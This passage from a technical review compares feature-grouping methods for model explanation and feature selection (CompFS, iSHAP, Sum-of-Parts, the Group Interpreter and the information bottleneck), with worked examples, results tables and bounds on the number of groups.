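In these experiments, the Group Interpreter learned from the true labels in each dataset. Masoomi and colleagues call it a feature selection method because its groups describe how the features relate to the real outcome, not how another model uses them. To explain a trained model, a user would replace the true labels with the model's outputs. Masoomi and colleagues describe this change but leave it to future research.

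L2X is already trained on the outputs of the model it explains. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes L2X's objective as fitting a new model to labels that a fixed classifier generates. The classifier can label any input, so L2X needs no human labels. If a disease model doesn't use an informative gene, a method trained on the true labels may still select that gene. A method trained on the model's outputs should not, unless the gene shares information with an input the model does use.

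Changing the labels affects only the second term of the Group Interpreter's objective. The first term, I(X̂;X), concerns only the inputs, so it favours the same groups of similar features whichever model the user explains. The final groups may still change, because the method optimises both terms together.

Using the model's outputs as training labels would not show which of two copies of a feature the model relies on. The earlier models 2x1 + x3 and x1 + x2 + x3, where x2 is a copy of x1, would produce the same labels and therefore the same explanations.

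The explanation would also be harder to test on the original model than one from L2X. L2X keeps the selected features at their original values, so a user can give the model the selected words and see whether its prediction changes. The Group Interpreter replaces each feature with its group's sum, so a user would have to restore the original values before running the model. In the worked example, the predictor receives (3, 3, 0, 0), although x1 and x2 are both 1.5.

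### Later methods

Several later methods share parts of this design, but the three below do not learn a separate grouping of the features for each input.

In a 2022 poster, *Group-wise Feature Selection for Supervised Learning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues group the inputs instead. Their method, GroupFS-MoE, learns a small number of feature lists and assigns each input to one of them, again using the Gumbel-softmax. With one list it is a global method, while a fully instance-wise method could use up to 2ᵈ lists for d features. In one simulation, the output depended on x1 and x2 when x11 was negative and on x3 to x6 otherwise. One learned list contained x1 and x2, and the other contained x3 to x6 and x11.

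Xiao and colleagues compared GroupFS-MoE with a simpler approach that runs INVASE and then clusters the selected sets. On three simulated datasets, GroupFS-MoE recovered the true division of the inputs more accurately, scoring 0.91 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for the simpler approach. On real data, its test error was lower for baseball salaries (0.306 against 0.342) but almost the same for Boston house prices (0.186 against 0.185). A few shared lists of features are easier to inspect than a separate list for every input, but they don't show which features are redundant with each other.

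Lifshitz, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery*, present a different method with a similar name, GroupFS. Like the Group Interpreter, it learns a membership matrix with the Gumbel-softmax, but it uses the same groups for every input and needs no labels. The three parts of its loss favour features whose values change little between similar inputs, put similar features in the same group, and penalise keeping many or large groups. On nine datasets, including images and biological measurements, the features it selected gave more accurate clusters of inputs than features selected by other unsupervised methods.

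GroupFS avoids the cancellation problem because it multiplies each feature by its group's gate, a number between 0 and 1, instead of adding features together. A group with the values 1.5 and −1.5 keeps both when its gate is 1. Opposite features may still end up in separate groups, because GroupFS builds its map of similar features from distances, as it does its map of similar inputs, and two opposite features are far apart.

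*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) uses groups that differ between images but does not learn them. Its method, P2P, first uses a standard algorithm to divide an image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. A network then selects some of these regions, and a classifier receives the image with all other regions blacked out.

They chose regions because neighbouring pixels are redundant. A mask that hides 80% of an image in an evenly spaced pattern barely affects the prediction, since each visible pixel carries much the same information as its hidden neighbours. The visible pixels are a small set that is sufficient for the prediction, but they do not show which part of the image matters. Hiding a whole region also hides most of the neighbouring pixels that carry the same information.

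P2P also adjusts how much of the image it shows. During training, it limits each image to a random share of its pixels, between 5% and 100%. To explain a new image, it starts with a low limit and raises it until the classifier reaches the level of certainty the user chose. An easy image may need only one or two regions, while a harder one may need most of the picture.

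## Groups whose features work together

The Group Interpreter and GroupFS put similar features together. A geneticist may instead want to know which mutations cause a disease only in combination. Two such mutations belong together because of how the output depends on them, but they can be statistically independent, so a method that looks for similar features would not pair them.

A clinic can drop one of two copies and lose nothing, but dropping one of two such partners makes the other useless.

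### A test that finds both partners and copies

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, present iSHAP, which groups features that interact in the model and then gives each group its groupShapley score. For each pair of features i and j, it calculates

I(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)

This is zero when the two contributions simply add up. iSHAP averages it over random sets S and uses a t-test to decide whether the average differs from zero. It then looks for the division into groups that minimises

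(f(x) − Σ v(group))² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group)

and considers only groups whose members are linked by interacting pairs. The table applies the pair formula to two earlier models at an input of ones, with S empty.

| Pair | Removal rule | Each feature alone | Both together | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners x1 and x3 in h = 2 × x1 × x3 | Either | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Copies x1 and x2 in g = x1 + x2 + x3 | Conditional | 2 | 2 | 2 |
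| Copies x1 and x2 in g = x1 + x2 + x3 | Marginal | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under conditional removal, the t-test flags the copies as well as the partners. The search then joins the copies too, because scoring all three features of g separately gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 when the output is 3. The sign of I can't be used to distinguish copies from partners, since it flips for the partners when x3 is −1. Marginal removal avoids this because it breaks the link between the copies, so only interactions inside the model remain.

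In one example, a model predicted whether hospital patients with Covid-19 would survive. For a 55-year-old, ordinary Shapley values showed high blood pressure raising predicted survival by 7.1 percentage points, although it is a known risk factor. iSHAP grouped it with the patient's age and diabetes, and attributed 18.6 of the group's 28.8 points to the combination of the three. High blood pressure and diabetes lowered predicted survival less at 55 than among the older patients who made up most of the data.

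*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) also groups features by interaction. It splits a model into parts that share no features and gives each part a single score, so it never divides the credit for an interaction.

### CompFS: several selectors and one sum

iSHAP explains one prediction of a finished model. CompFS, which Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, learns one set of groups for a whole dataset while it learns to predict the output. It looks for as many groups as possible such that removing any member makes its group much less predictive. Two exact copies can never form a group under this definition, because removing one leaves the group as predictive as before.

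CompFS trains several small networks, or selectors, side by side:

1. Each selector i has its own gates, which keep feature k with probability πₖᵢ. During training, the gates use a smooth approximation to a yes-or-no draw, much like the Gumbel-softmax.
2. Features behind closed gates take their average value.
3. The selector turns the remaining features into a list of numbers and makes its own prediction from them.
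4. CompFS also adds up weighted versions of all the selectors' lists to make the overall prediction.
5. After training, a selector's group consists of the features with a probability above 0.7. CompFS ignores empty and repeated groups.

The loss has four parts:

Σᵢ errorᵢ + β Σᵢ (mean of πᵢ)² + β_E × (error of the overall prediction) + β_R Σ πᵢ·πⱼ, with the last sum over all pairs of selectors

The squared term penalises large groups. With d features, the penalty is 4β/d² for one selector that keeps two features, but only 2β/d² in total for two selectors that keep one each. The last term penalises selectors for keeping the same features. CompFS therefore puts features in separate groups unless it needs them in the same group to predict well. For example, a function of x1 plus a function of x3 cannot reproduce x1 × x3 when both features take positive and negative values, so these two should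 stay in one group.

Imrie and colleagues tested CompFS with five selectors. The four simulated datasets had 500 features each, and the three chemistry datasets had 84 yes-or-no features recording which fragments a molecule contained. The last two columns give similarity scores for CompFS and for an ideal selector that finds all the right features but returns them as a single group. A score of 1 means the groups are exactly right.

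| Output is 1 when | True groups | False discoveries | CompFS | Ideal selector, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0.55 or x2 > 0.55 | {1}, {2} | 0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| x1x2 > 0.3 or x3x4 > 0.3 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| x1x2 > 0.3 or x1x3 > 0.3 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 0% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| x1x4 > 0.3 or x7x10 > 0.3, with near-copies | {1, 4}, {7, 10} | 51.9% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Ether, or no alkyne | {ether}, {alkyne} | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
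| (Amine or no benzene) and no ether | {amine, benzene}, {ether} | 0% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| (Benzene and no carbonyl) or (alkyne and no ether) | {benzene, carbonyl}, {alkyne, ether} | 7.3% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In 2022 tests, CompFS did well when the features were independent and the groups did not overlap. When two groups shared x1, it usually merged them into one group, {1, 2, 3}. When every feature had two near-copies, about half of the features it selected were wrong. In the last chemistry dataset, it sometimes picked esters, which were not in the rule but contain both a carbonyl and an ether.

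The amine rule also shows that the "true" groups can depend on how the rule is written. The same rule can be written as a score that gives a molecule 1 point for having an amine, 1 for having no benzene and 2 for having no ether, and predicts 1 when the total is at least 3. This version has three single-feature groups, so a model that adds up its groups can reproduce the rule exactly without pairing amine with benzene.

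Imrie and colleagues also clustered the true features by correlation. On the rule with two separate products, this scored 0.58, far below the 0.90 of CompFS, because the features were independent and their correlations did not show which ones the rule multiplied. Clustering scored a perfect 1.00 on the first chemistry dataset, but only because two features can be put into two clusters in just one way.

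On handwritten digits, four CompFS groups of 15 pixels gave accuracies of 72% to 81% separately and 95% together. On breast cancer data, CompFS used 25 of 489 genes to predict whether tumours had progesterone receptors. It scored 0.830 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.869 for a network that used every gene. Imrie and colleagues found published links to breast cancer for all but one of the selected genes, and known interactions between genes in the same group. This evidence is hard to weigh without knowing how often the same search would succeed for randomly chosen genes.

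### What the penalties do to two exact copies

Suppose Y is a fair coin flip, x1 and x2 both equal Y, and the other 498 features are irrelevant. Two selectors pick features, with the penalty weights that Imrie and colleagues used for their simulated data. A selector that picks neither x1 nor x2 has an error of 0.69, and one that picks either has an error of 0. The overall prediction is perfect in every row, so the table omits it.

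| First selector keeps | Second selector keeps | Selectors' errors | Size penalty | Overlap penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Nothing | 0.69 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.69 |
| x1 and x2 | Nothing | 0.69 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.69 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 | 0.0008 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| x1 | x2 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |

The objective is lowest when each group contains one copy. The overlap penalty only compares which columns the selectors keep, so it does not penalize two groups for containing the same information in different columns. The resulting groups, {x1} and {x2}, are the same as for the first simulated rule, where the two features were independent and each mattered separately, so a reader cannot tell the two situations apart from the groups alone.

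If Y depends on x1 × x3 instead, the second selector can use the copy x2 only by also keeping x3, which adds an overlap penalty of 26.8. Leaving the selector empty gives a lower loss, so CompFS drops one copy. The same penalty probably explains why it merged the overlapping groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. In the dataset with near-copies, x1 and x4 both had substitutes, so a spare selector could use a second version of the pair without overlap, which is a likely source of the false discoveries.

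Lifshitz and colleagues later compared CompFS with GroupFS on data about school students. GroupFS grouped weekday drinking with weekend drinking, and the mother's job with both parents' education. CompFS put single features in separate groups, which Lifshitz and colleagues describe as "effectively reverting to individual feature selection". But GroupFS groups similar features, and students who drink at weekends are probably more likely to drink on weekdays too. Grouping the two in CompFS makes sense only if they affect grades jointly, so its single-feature groups are not necessarily a mistake.

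### Why single scores cannot describe a product

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study networks whose prediction is a sum of contributions, each from a known set of features. They ask how well such contributions can match a target function f* when only some features are visible. For a set S of visible features, with all others set to 0, the insertion error is

| f*(x_S) − f*(0) − Σ αᵢ |, summed over the groups i that lie entirely inside S

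where αᵢ is the contribution of group i. The total insertion error adds this up over all sets S. Take f* = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1).

| Visible features | True change in output | Error with scores 0 and 0 | Error with scores ½ and ½ | Error with one group score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

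With one score per feature, the total error is |α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|, which is always at least 1. Both scores must be 0 to be correct when either feature is visible alone, but they must add up to 1 to be correct when both are visible. A group score avoids this conflict because it counts only when both features are visible.

A longer product does not increase the total error, because scoring every feature 0 is wrong only when all of them are visible. You et al. therefore base their lower bound on two overlapping products. They split d features into three equal parts, multiply the first part by the second and the second by the third, and add the results. The smallest case is x1x2 + x2x3. At an input of ones, the best individual feature scores are 0, 1 and 0, with a total error of 2. For larger d, the theorem gives the lower bound as a linear program. They solved it for up to 20 features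 and fitted an exponential curve to the results, so the exponential growth is a conjecture. They also prove that a sum of m products needs at most m groups to bring the error to zero.

The total error grows more slowly than the number of sets, so the average error per set falls. With 18 features, scoring every feature 0 gives a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, an average of about 0.0005. The paper's results for deletion, which hides features from the full input, are stronger evidence against single scores. If the target is a product of 20 features, hiding any of them takes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every possible set would have to add up to 1. The fitted curve for this case implies an average error of at least about 0.18 per set.

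In these theorems, the features that You et al. call "correlated" are ones that the target function multiplies together. The proofs involve no data distribution and consider only an input of ones, so even independent coin flips count as correlated if the target multiplies them. Two exact copies added together, as in x1 + x2, do not count, and giving each feature its own score of 1 describes that sum without any insertion error. The theorems therefore support grouping features that interact, but give no reason to group features that repeat each other.

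### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

Sum-of-Parts turns an existing network, called the backbone, into a network that adds up predictions from groups. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. **Group generator.** A trainable copy of the backbone, up to its second-to-last layer, describes each of the image's 196 square patches. An attention layer, which scores patches by comparing their descriptions, then produces one list of patch scores per group. Each group keeps the top 20% of patches. There are up to 20 groups, and they may overlap.
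2. **Frozen backbone.** The original network, whose weights never change, makes one prediction per group from an image in which all other patches are blank.
3. **Group selector.** A second attention layer compares the backbone's internal description of each masked image with the class in question and gives the group a weight. It uses the sparsemax function, which sets small weights to exactly zero.
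4. **Sum.** The final prediction is c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ, where yᵢ is the backbone's output for group i and cᵢ is the group's weight.

For example, sparsemax turns the raw scores 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1 into the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while the usual softmax would give 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. If the backbone's outputs for "beagle" are 5 and 2 for the first two groups, those groups contribute 3.0 and 0.8 to a final output of 3.8.

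Training uses only the correct labels for whole images. Choosing the top 20% of patches is not differentiable, which blocks learning, so during training the method also multiplies each group's output by the attention on its selected patches minus the attention on the rest.

This procedure does not test whether the patches in a group interact. Patches in the same group can both repeat and complement each other, as when neighbouring patches of a dog's ear partly show the same thing and partly complete its outline. Groups can also repeat each other. If the backbone represents two groups identically, the selector gives them equal weights, so they split the credit just as two copied features do.

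### Accuracy and the shape of the masks

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the main object. Sum-of-Parts misclassified 26.7% of the images, compared with 9.7% for the unmodified backbone. The closest competitor, which gave the backbone only the 20% of patches with the highest Shapley values, misclassified 30.6%. On a reading-comprehension task, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 36.6%, level with the best competitor, compared with 31.8% for the backbone.

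The contributions add up exactly to the prediction of Sum-of-Parts, but Sum-of-Parts is a new model, separate from the original backbone. The gap in error between the two means that the backbone was right and Sum-of-Parts was wrong on at least 17% of the photographs. For those photographs, an exact explanation of the Sum-of-Parts prediction cannot explain the backbone's prediction.

The groups' overlap with the outlined objects, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.630. The next best method scored 0.511. Part of this difference may come from the design, because You and colleagues blurred the patch scores for photographs to make the groups more contiguous, and objects are contiguous too.

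They also checked for the problem that affected the Group Interpreter's digits, where the shape of a group could reveal the label. They trained separate networks to guess an image's class from the masks alone. With masks from Sum-of-Parts, a convolutional network, a standard type for images, was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes. With masks from a competitor based on the FullGrad attribution method, it was right 13.40% of the time. However, a linear classifier reached 2.62% with the Sum-of-Parts masks, about 26 times chance, so the masks contain some information about the label. With masks based on LIME, an older attribution method, the convolutional network also scored 0.10% and the linear classifier scored 2.58%.

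### Voids and clusters in maps of matter

Cosmologists map matter by measuring how it bends the light of distant galaxies. You et al. used simulated maps of this kind to study which structures a network relies on when it estimates Ωₘ, the average density of matter in the universe, and σ₈, a measure of how unevenly matter is spread.

| Structure | Average weight for Ωₘ | Average weight for σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
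| Voids, large regions with little matter | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters, small regions with a great deal | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Many voids received the full weight of a prediction, while most clusters received only part of it. This agrees with earlier work that found voids to be the most important feature in maps with little noise.

The comparison does not show that voids are more informative for their size, because voids cover much more of the sky. You and colleagues ask whether the voids' higher weight should be surprising. The labels are also loose, since the paper's measure of how well groups match these structures labels a group a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are very dense. Nearly all of the group's area can therefore be something else. The maps had no realistic noise or measurement errors, which You and colleagues leave for future work.

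### What interactions cost

Models that add up terms for groups of features are harder to explain with certainty than models that add up terms for single features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the predicted class stays the same, whatever values the other features take within a chosen range.

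If each term uses one feature, the number of checks in the search is proportional to the size of the model. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once terms can combine even a small, fixed number of features, the problem is as hard as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, the number of checks then grows exponentially in the worst case.

Their example shows how examining terms separately can underestimate the lowest possible sum when the terms share a feature. A model adds one term for x1 and x2 to another for x2 and x3, and predicts the positive class if the sum is at least 0. Suppose x1 and x3 are fixed. If x2 = 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if x2 = 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so fixing x1 and x3 guarantees the prediction. But a program that examines the terms separately finds a worst case of −2 for each and a total of −4, which cannot happen because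 x2 has only one value at a time.

The search becomes manageable again if the program first merges all groups that share features and the merged groups stay small. On nine datasets, explanations for models built this way were smaller on average than those from a standard method that removes features one at a time. For home-equity loans, the average explanation used 21.1% of the features, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. In a test on bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of up to four, but the search became much harder.

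Unlike conditional removal, these guarantees allow the hidden features to vary separately, so fixing x1 does not fix its copy x2. If a model adds the two, the smallest guaranteed set may have to include both, even though in real data either one determines the other.

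## How many groups preserve the relevant information

CompFS starts with five selectors in its tests, Sum-of-Parts uses up to 20 groups, and the Group Interpreter needs the number of groups, k, before training. In each case, the user picks the number. Masoomi and colleagues ask whether theory can determine the smallest k for which the grouped input still has all the information about the output.

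The answer depends on what happens inside a group. GroupShapley leaves every feature as it is, so it loses nothing even with a single group. The Group Interpreter adds up the features in each group and passes on only the k sums. Write T_G(X) for these sums, where G is the matrix that assigns features to groups. The question is then how small k can be if some G with k groups has to satisfy

I(T_G(X);Y) = I(X;Y)

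Masoomi and colleagues also ask how many groups the selector must keep, but their theorems cover the case where it keeps all of them.

### Grouping can only lose information

Let Z be anything calculated from X. The chain rule splits the joint information I(X,Z;Y) in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

Anyone who knows X can work out Z, so I(Z;Y|X) = 0. Therefore

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0

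By the data processing inequality, a variable Z computed from the features cannot contain more information about the output than the features do. The information lost is whatever the features would still add about the output once Z is known. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* treats this loss as a tradeoff for a simpler description.

Merging two groups replaces their two sums with a single total, which can't add information. Splitting a group therefore can't remove any, so the best grouping with k + 1 groups preserves at least as much information as the best one with k. A poorly chosen grouping can still preserve less than a good one with fewer groups. If Y is the sign of x1 + x2, and x3 and x4 are noise, the two groups {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} preserve all the information about Y, but the three groups {x1, x3}, {x2} and {x4} lose some because the first mixes x1 with noise.

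Masoomi and colleagues first looked for groupings that preserve all information about X. If the features can take any real value, no such grouping has fewer groups than features, because raising x1 by 1 and lowering x2 by 1 leaves their sum unchanged. They call this "a disappointing result", but a grouping can lose information about X and still keep all the information about Y.

### One group for each relevant feature

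Let U be the set of relevant features in the broad sense defined earlier, those that are informative about Y alone or given some set A of features. Theorem 3 of the paper states that some grouping keeps all the information about Y if

k ≥ |U| + 1

or, when all d features are relevant, if k ≥ d. A simple grouping reaches this number. Each relevant feature gets its own group, and the irrelevant features share one more. The proof takes three steps:

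1. Adding the irrelevant features one at a time contributes nothing at any step, by the definition of U. So I(X;Y) equals the information in the relevant features alone.
2. The sums include every relevant feature unchanged, so they have at least that much information.
3. By the data processing inequality, they cannot have more than I(X;Y).

The extra group exists because the Group Interpreter must assign every feature to a group, and adding noise to a relevant feature would obscure it. The selector can then switch off the extra group without losing relevant information.

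Masoomi and colleagues describe |U| + 1 as a lower bound on k, but they prove only that this many groups are enough, and often far fewer will do. Suppose ten features are copies of one normally distributed quantity, Y is its sign, and an eleventh feature is independent noise. All ten copies are relevant, so the theorem gives k = 11, which puts each feature in its own group. Two groups are enough, one for the copies and one for the noise, because the copies add up to ten times the original quantity, whose sign is still Y.

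The grouping described above joins only irrelevant features and keeps redundant ones apart, although the purpose of the method is to join redundant features. One reviewer of the paper by Masoomi and colleagues called the theorem "weak" and possibly not useful, but listed the choice of the number of groups among the paper's strengths.

No smaller formula based only on |U| always gives enough groups. If Y consists of noisy measurements of ten independent normal features, and there is also an irrelevant feature, all eleven groups are necessary. But the three steps work for any sufficient set M, not just for U. Giving each member of M its own group and putting the remaining features in one more takes at most |M| + 1 groups. For the ten copies, M can be {x1}, which gives two groups. In the earlier chain x1 → x2 → x3 → Y, M is {x3}, which also gives two, while the theorem gives three.

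With ten copies, however, this second recipe puts x1 in one group and the other nine copies in with the noise. It loses no information, but it hides the redundancy the groups were supposed to reveal. The number of groups therefore does not indicate whether a grouping is good. The random groupings that Kim and Park tested also illustrate this.

The smallest k can also depend on which values the features happen to take. If the ten copies and the noise feature are each either 1 or −1, the sum of all eleven is 11, 9, −9 or −11. The sign of the sum determines the value of the copies, so a single group is enough.

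### The theorem's count and the paper's experiments

The nine simulated datasets described earlier had four patterned features, x1 to x4, and six noise features. The table compares the number of groups the theorem gives, worked out from the definition of U, with the number Masoomi and colleagues report for the Group Interpreter when it kept every group.

| Output depends on | Correlated features | Relevant features | k from Theorem 3 | k reported | Accuracy |
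|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x3 | {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} | 4 | 5 | 3 | 96.9% |
| x1 × x3 | {x1, x3} and {x2, x4} | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| x1 × x3 | {x1, x3, x4}, with x2 separate | 3 | 4 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Four squares, or four different functions | Any of the three patterns | 4 | 5 | 3 | 97.6% to 100% |

In every row, the reported k is the number of correlated groups that matter for the output, plus one group for everything else. This matches what a person would expect from the redundancy in the data, and it is always smaller than the theorem's number. The features in a group were correlated but not necessarily identical, so summing them may have lost some information. High accuracy shows only that any loss did little harm to the predictions.

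Masoomi and colleagues also plotted accuracy as they increased k one step at a time, and they report that it did not decline after k passed their predicted bound. One would expect this if the bound is sufficient, but it is weak evidence for the bound because extra groups can never reduce the information that the best grouping keeps. Showing that the bound is necessary would require a loss of information just below it, and the table shows little sign of one.

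### Counting with correlations

Finding U is impractical. Each feature has 2ᵈ⁻¹ possible sets A, and each set requires an estimate of conditional mutual information. Masoomi and colleagues therefore define a second set, C, in the same way as U but with correlation ρ in place of mutual information:

C = features with ρ(Xⱼ;Y) ≠ 0, or with ρ(Xⱼ;Y|A) ≠ 0 for some set A

Theorem 4 states that |C| ≤ |U|, because correlated variables are always dependent. For normally distributed data, |C| = |U|, since zero correlation then implies independence. The paper recommends |C| + 1 as the bound on k, or d if C contains every feature.

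In other cases, the guarantee doesn't cover the smaller count, because Theorem 3 requires at least |U| + 1 groups and |C| + 1 may be fewer. For example, let X1 be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Y = X1², and let X2 be independent noise with the same three values. The correlation between X1 and Y is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, and knowing X2 doesn't change that. C is therefore empty, and the recommended number is 1.

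With one group, only X1 + X2 remains. A sum of 1 can come from 1 + 0, where Y = 1, or from 0 + 1, where Y = 0. The sum keeps 0.17 of the 0.92 bits of information about Y. Theorem 3 gives two groups, which keep all 0.92 bits.

In a similar rule from the paper, the output depends on the sum of four squares, so no single feature is correlated with it when the features are symmetric around zero. The correlation count can also be too high, again because of copies, since ten copies of a feature correlated with Y all belong to C.

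Using correlation does not reduce the number of sets A to check. Few correlations in a finite sample are exactly zero, so an analyst would also need a significance test to decide which features belong to C.

Both counts describe a whole dataset, although the paper presents its bound as a way to find the number of groups for each input. When the groups change between inputs, their shape can also carry information. This is how two groups preserved the information in four independent coins in the earlier example. A method that groups each input separately can therefore keep all the information with fewer groups than any fixed grouping needs.

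### Many sufficient sets, few groups

Suppose Y consists of three independent, normally distributed quantities, and the dataset has four copies of each. Theorem 3 gives k = 12, because all twelve features are relevant. A smallest sufficient set contains one copy of each quantity, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such sets. Three groups, each containing the four copies of one quantity, describe all 64 sets.

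The theorem's count is too high here because U includes features that are not individually necessary. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) relates relevance to Markov boundaries, the sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A strongly relevant feature, which adds information whatever else is known, belongs to every boundary, and an irrelevant feature belongs to none. A weakly relevant feature may belong to some boundaries but not others. In the example, no feature is strongly relevant, and each copy belongs to 16 of the 64 boundaries.

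Faithful data have only one Markov boundary. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) presents a test for whether other data do too. The test collects every feature that adds information about Y given all the others and checks whether the collected features are sufficient. The boundary is unique exactly when they are. With the three sets of copies, the collection is empty, so the test gives the correct result, that there is more than one boundary.

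Biologists encountered this problem when different studies of the same disease produced different lists of predictive genes. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) proves that a gene set predicts as well as possible and contains no superfluous genes exactly when it is a Markov boundary. The paper's algorithm, TIE*, finds one boundary, removes some of its genes from the data and searches again, keeping any new set that predicts as well as the first.

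In a simulation with 72 boundaries, TIE* found all 72, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000. A simpler method, which removes every variable it has already selected before searching again, found only one because the boundaries shared a variable. The number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of genes, so listing them all is not always feasible.

Nilsson and colleagues consider cases with several boundaries rare, while Statnikov and colleagues describe them as common in real applications. Small samples explain part of this disagreement, because they make slightly unequal sets look equally good. Statnikov and Aliferis tested the effect of sample size on data simulated to resemble real gene expression. The number of equally predictive sets fell as the sample grew, but it stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples up to 30,000. Some of the redundancy therefore seems to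 be real, although even 30,000 samples are too few to distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference.

Features that can replace each other cannot always share a sum. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* defines two sets of features as having equivalent information about Y if each is informative but adds nothing once the other is known. Let a, b and c be independent coins with values 0 and 1, and let

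x1 = a + 2b, x2 = a + 2c, Y = a

Each feature is odd exactly when a = 1, so either one determines Y and the two have equivalent information. But their sum, 2(a + b + c), mixes a with the other two coins and gives only 0.31 bits about Y. An analyst could still report x1 and x2 as a group, but would have to keep one of them at its original value instead of adding them.

### The cost of merging two clusters

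Exact preservation is a strict requirement, and near-copies rarely meet it. An analyst may prefer to give up a little information for a much shorter explanation. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method*, makes this trade explicit. It looks for a compressed version Z of X that minimises

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term measures how much detail Z keeps about X. β sets how much more detail the analyst will let Z keep to gain one more bit about the output.

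The original method merges the values of one variable, whereas feature grouping merges several variables. The two coincide in text, where the variable is the word at a random position in a document and its values are the words of the vocabulary. A classifier's features are often the counts of each word, so merging two words means adding two features. Dhillon, Mallela and Kumar, in *A Divisive Information-Theoretic Feature Clustering Algorithm for Text Classification*, present such word clusters as an alternative to discarding words.

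The greedy algorithm of Slonim and Tishby, in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that loses the least information about Y. If the clusters have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the loss is

cost = (p₁ + p₂) × [H(Y | merged cluster) − average of H(Y | each cluster)]

with the average weighted by p₁ and p₂. The part in brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when both clusters predict the same probabilities for Y.

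Suppose Y is the topic of an article, either sport or politics. "Goalkeeper", "referee" and "senator" each make up 1% of all words, and "score" makes up 3%. Sports articles contain 90% of the occurrences of "goalkeeper". The table shows how much information about Y is lost by merging "goalkeeper" with each of the other words.

| Merged with "goalkeeper" | Share of occurrences in sport | Share for the merged cluster | Divergence in bits | Cost in bits per word |
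|---|---|---|---|---|
| "referee" | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| "score" | 60% | 67.5% | 0.064 | 0.0026 |
| "senator" | 10% | 50% | 0.531 | 0.0106 |

For "score", the merged cluster has an entropy of 0.910 bits, and the weighted average before the merge is ¼ × 0.469 + ¾ × 0.971 = 0.845 bits. The difference is 0.064 bits, and multiplying it by the combined probability of 0.04 gives an information loss of 0.0026 bits. The algorithm would therefore merge "goalkeeper" with "referee" first. Merging rare words loses little information even when they predict different things, because the loss is proportional to how often the words occur.

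Unlike in the correlation trees described earlier, merges in this tree are measured by their effect on the output. The tree also gives I(Z;Y) for every number of clusters, so the analyst can stop where the information lost per merge jumps. Slonim and Tishby found that this loss tended to grow as fewer clusters remained, but they did not prove that it always does.

For messages from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on religion, reducing 5,765 distinct strings to 50 clusters kept about 99.9% of the information about which discussion group a message came from. Six clusters kept about 90%. When the output Y distinguished 20 discussion groups, 50 clusters kept only about 70% of the information in 5,148 strings. The number of clusters needed therefore depends on how finely the output divides the data and on how redundant the strings are.

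A group for leftovers, like the one in Theorem 3, can also form without being designed in. Slonim, Friedman and Tishby, in *Agglomerative Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, clustered the 2,000 most informative words from four science discussion groups into 50 clusters. When the objective had no penalty for detail, the clusters were fairly similar in size. With a small penalty, almost half of the words, mostly the less informative ones, went into one cluster. Document clusters based on these word clusters also matched the real topics better, with an average correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.58.

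### Limited data and the choice of threshold

Even with this method, measured information alone does not determine the best number of groups. Still and Bialek point out in *How many clusters?* that more clusters always give a more detailed description, so the measured information keeps rising. In a finite sample, part of that rise is noise. Words that occur only a few times will seem to favour one topic by chance, and keeping them separate counts that chance pattern as information.

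Still and Bialek estimate this error and subtract it. When each value belongs to exactly one cluster, their leading correction comes to about

(number of clusters × number of output classes) / (2N ln 2) bits

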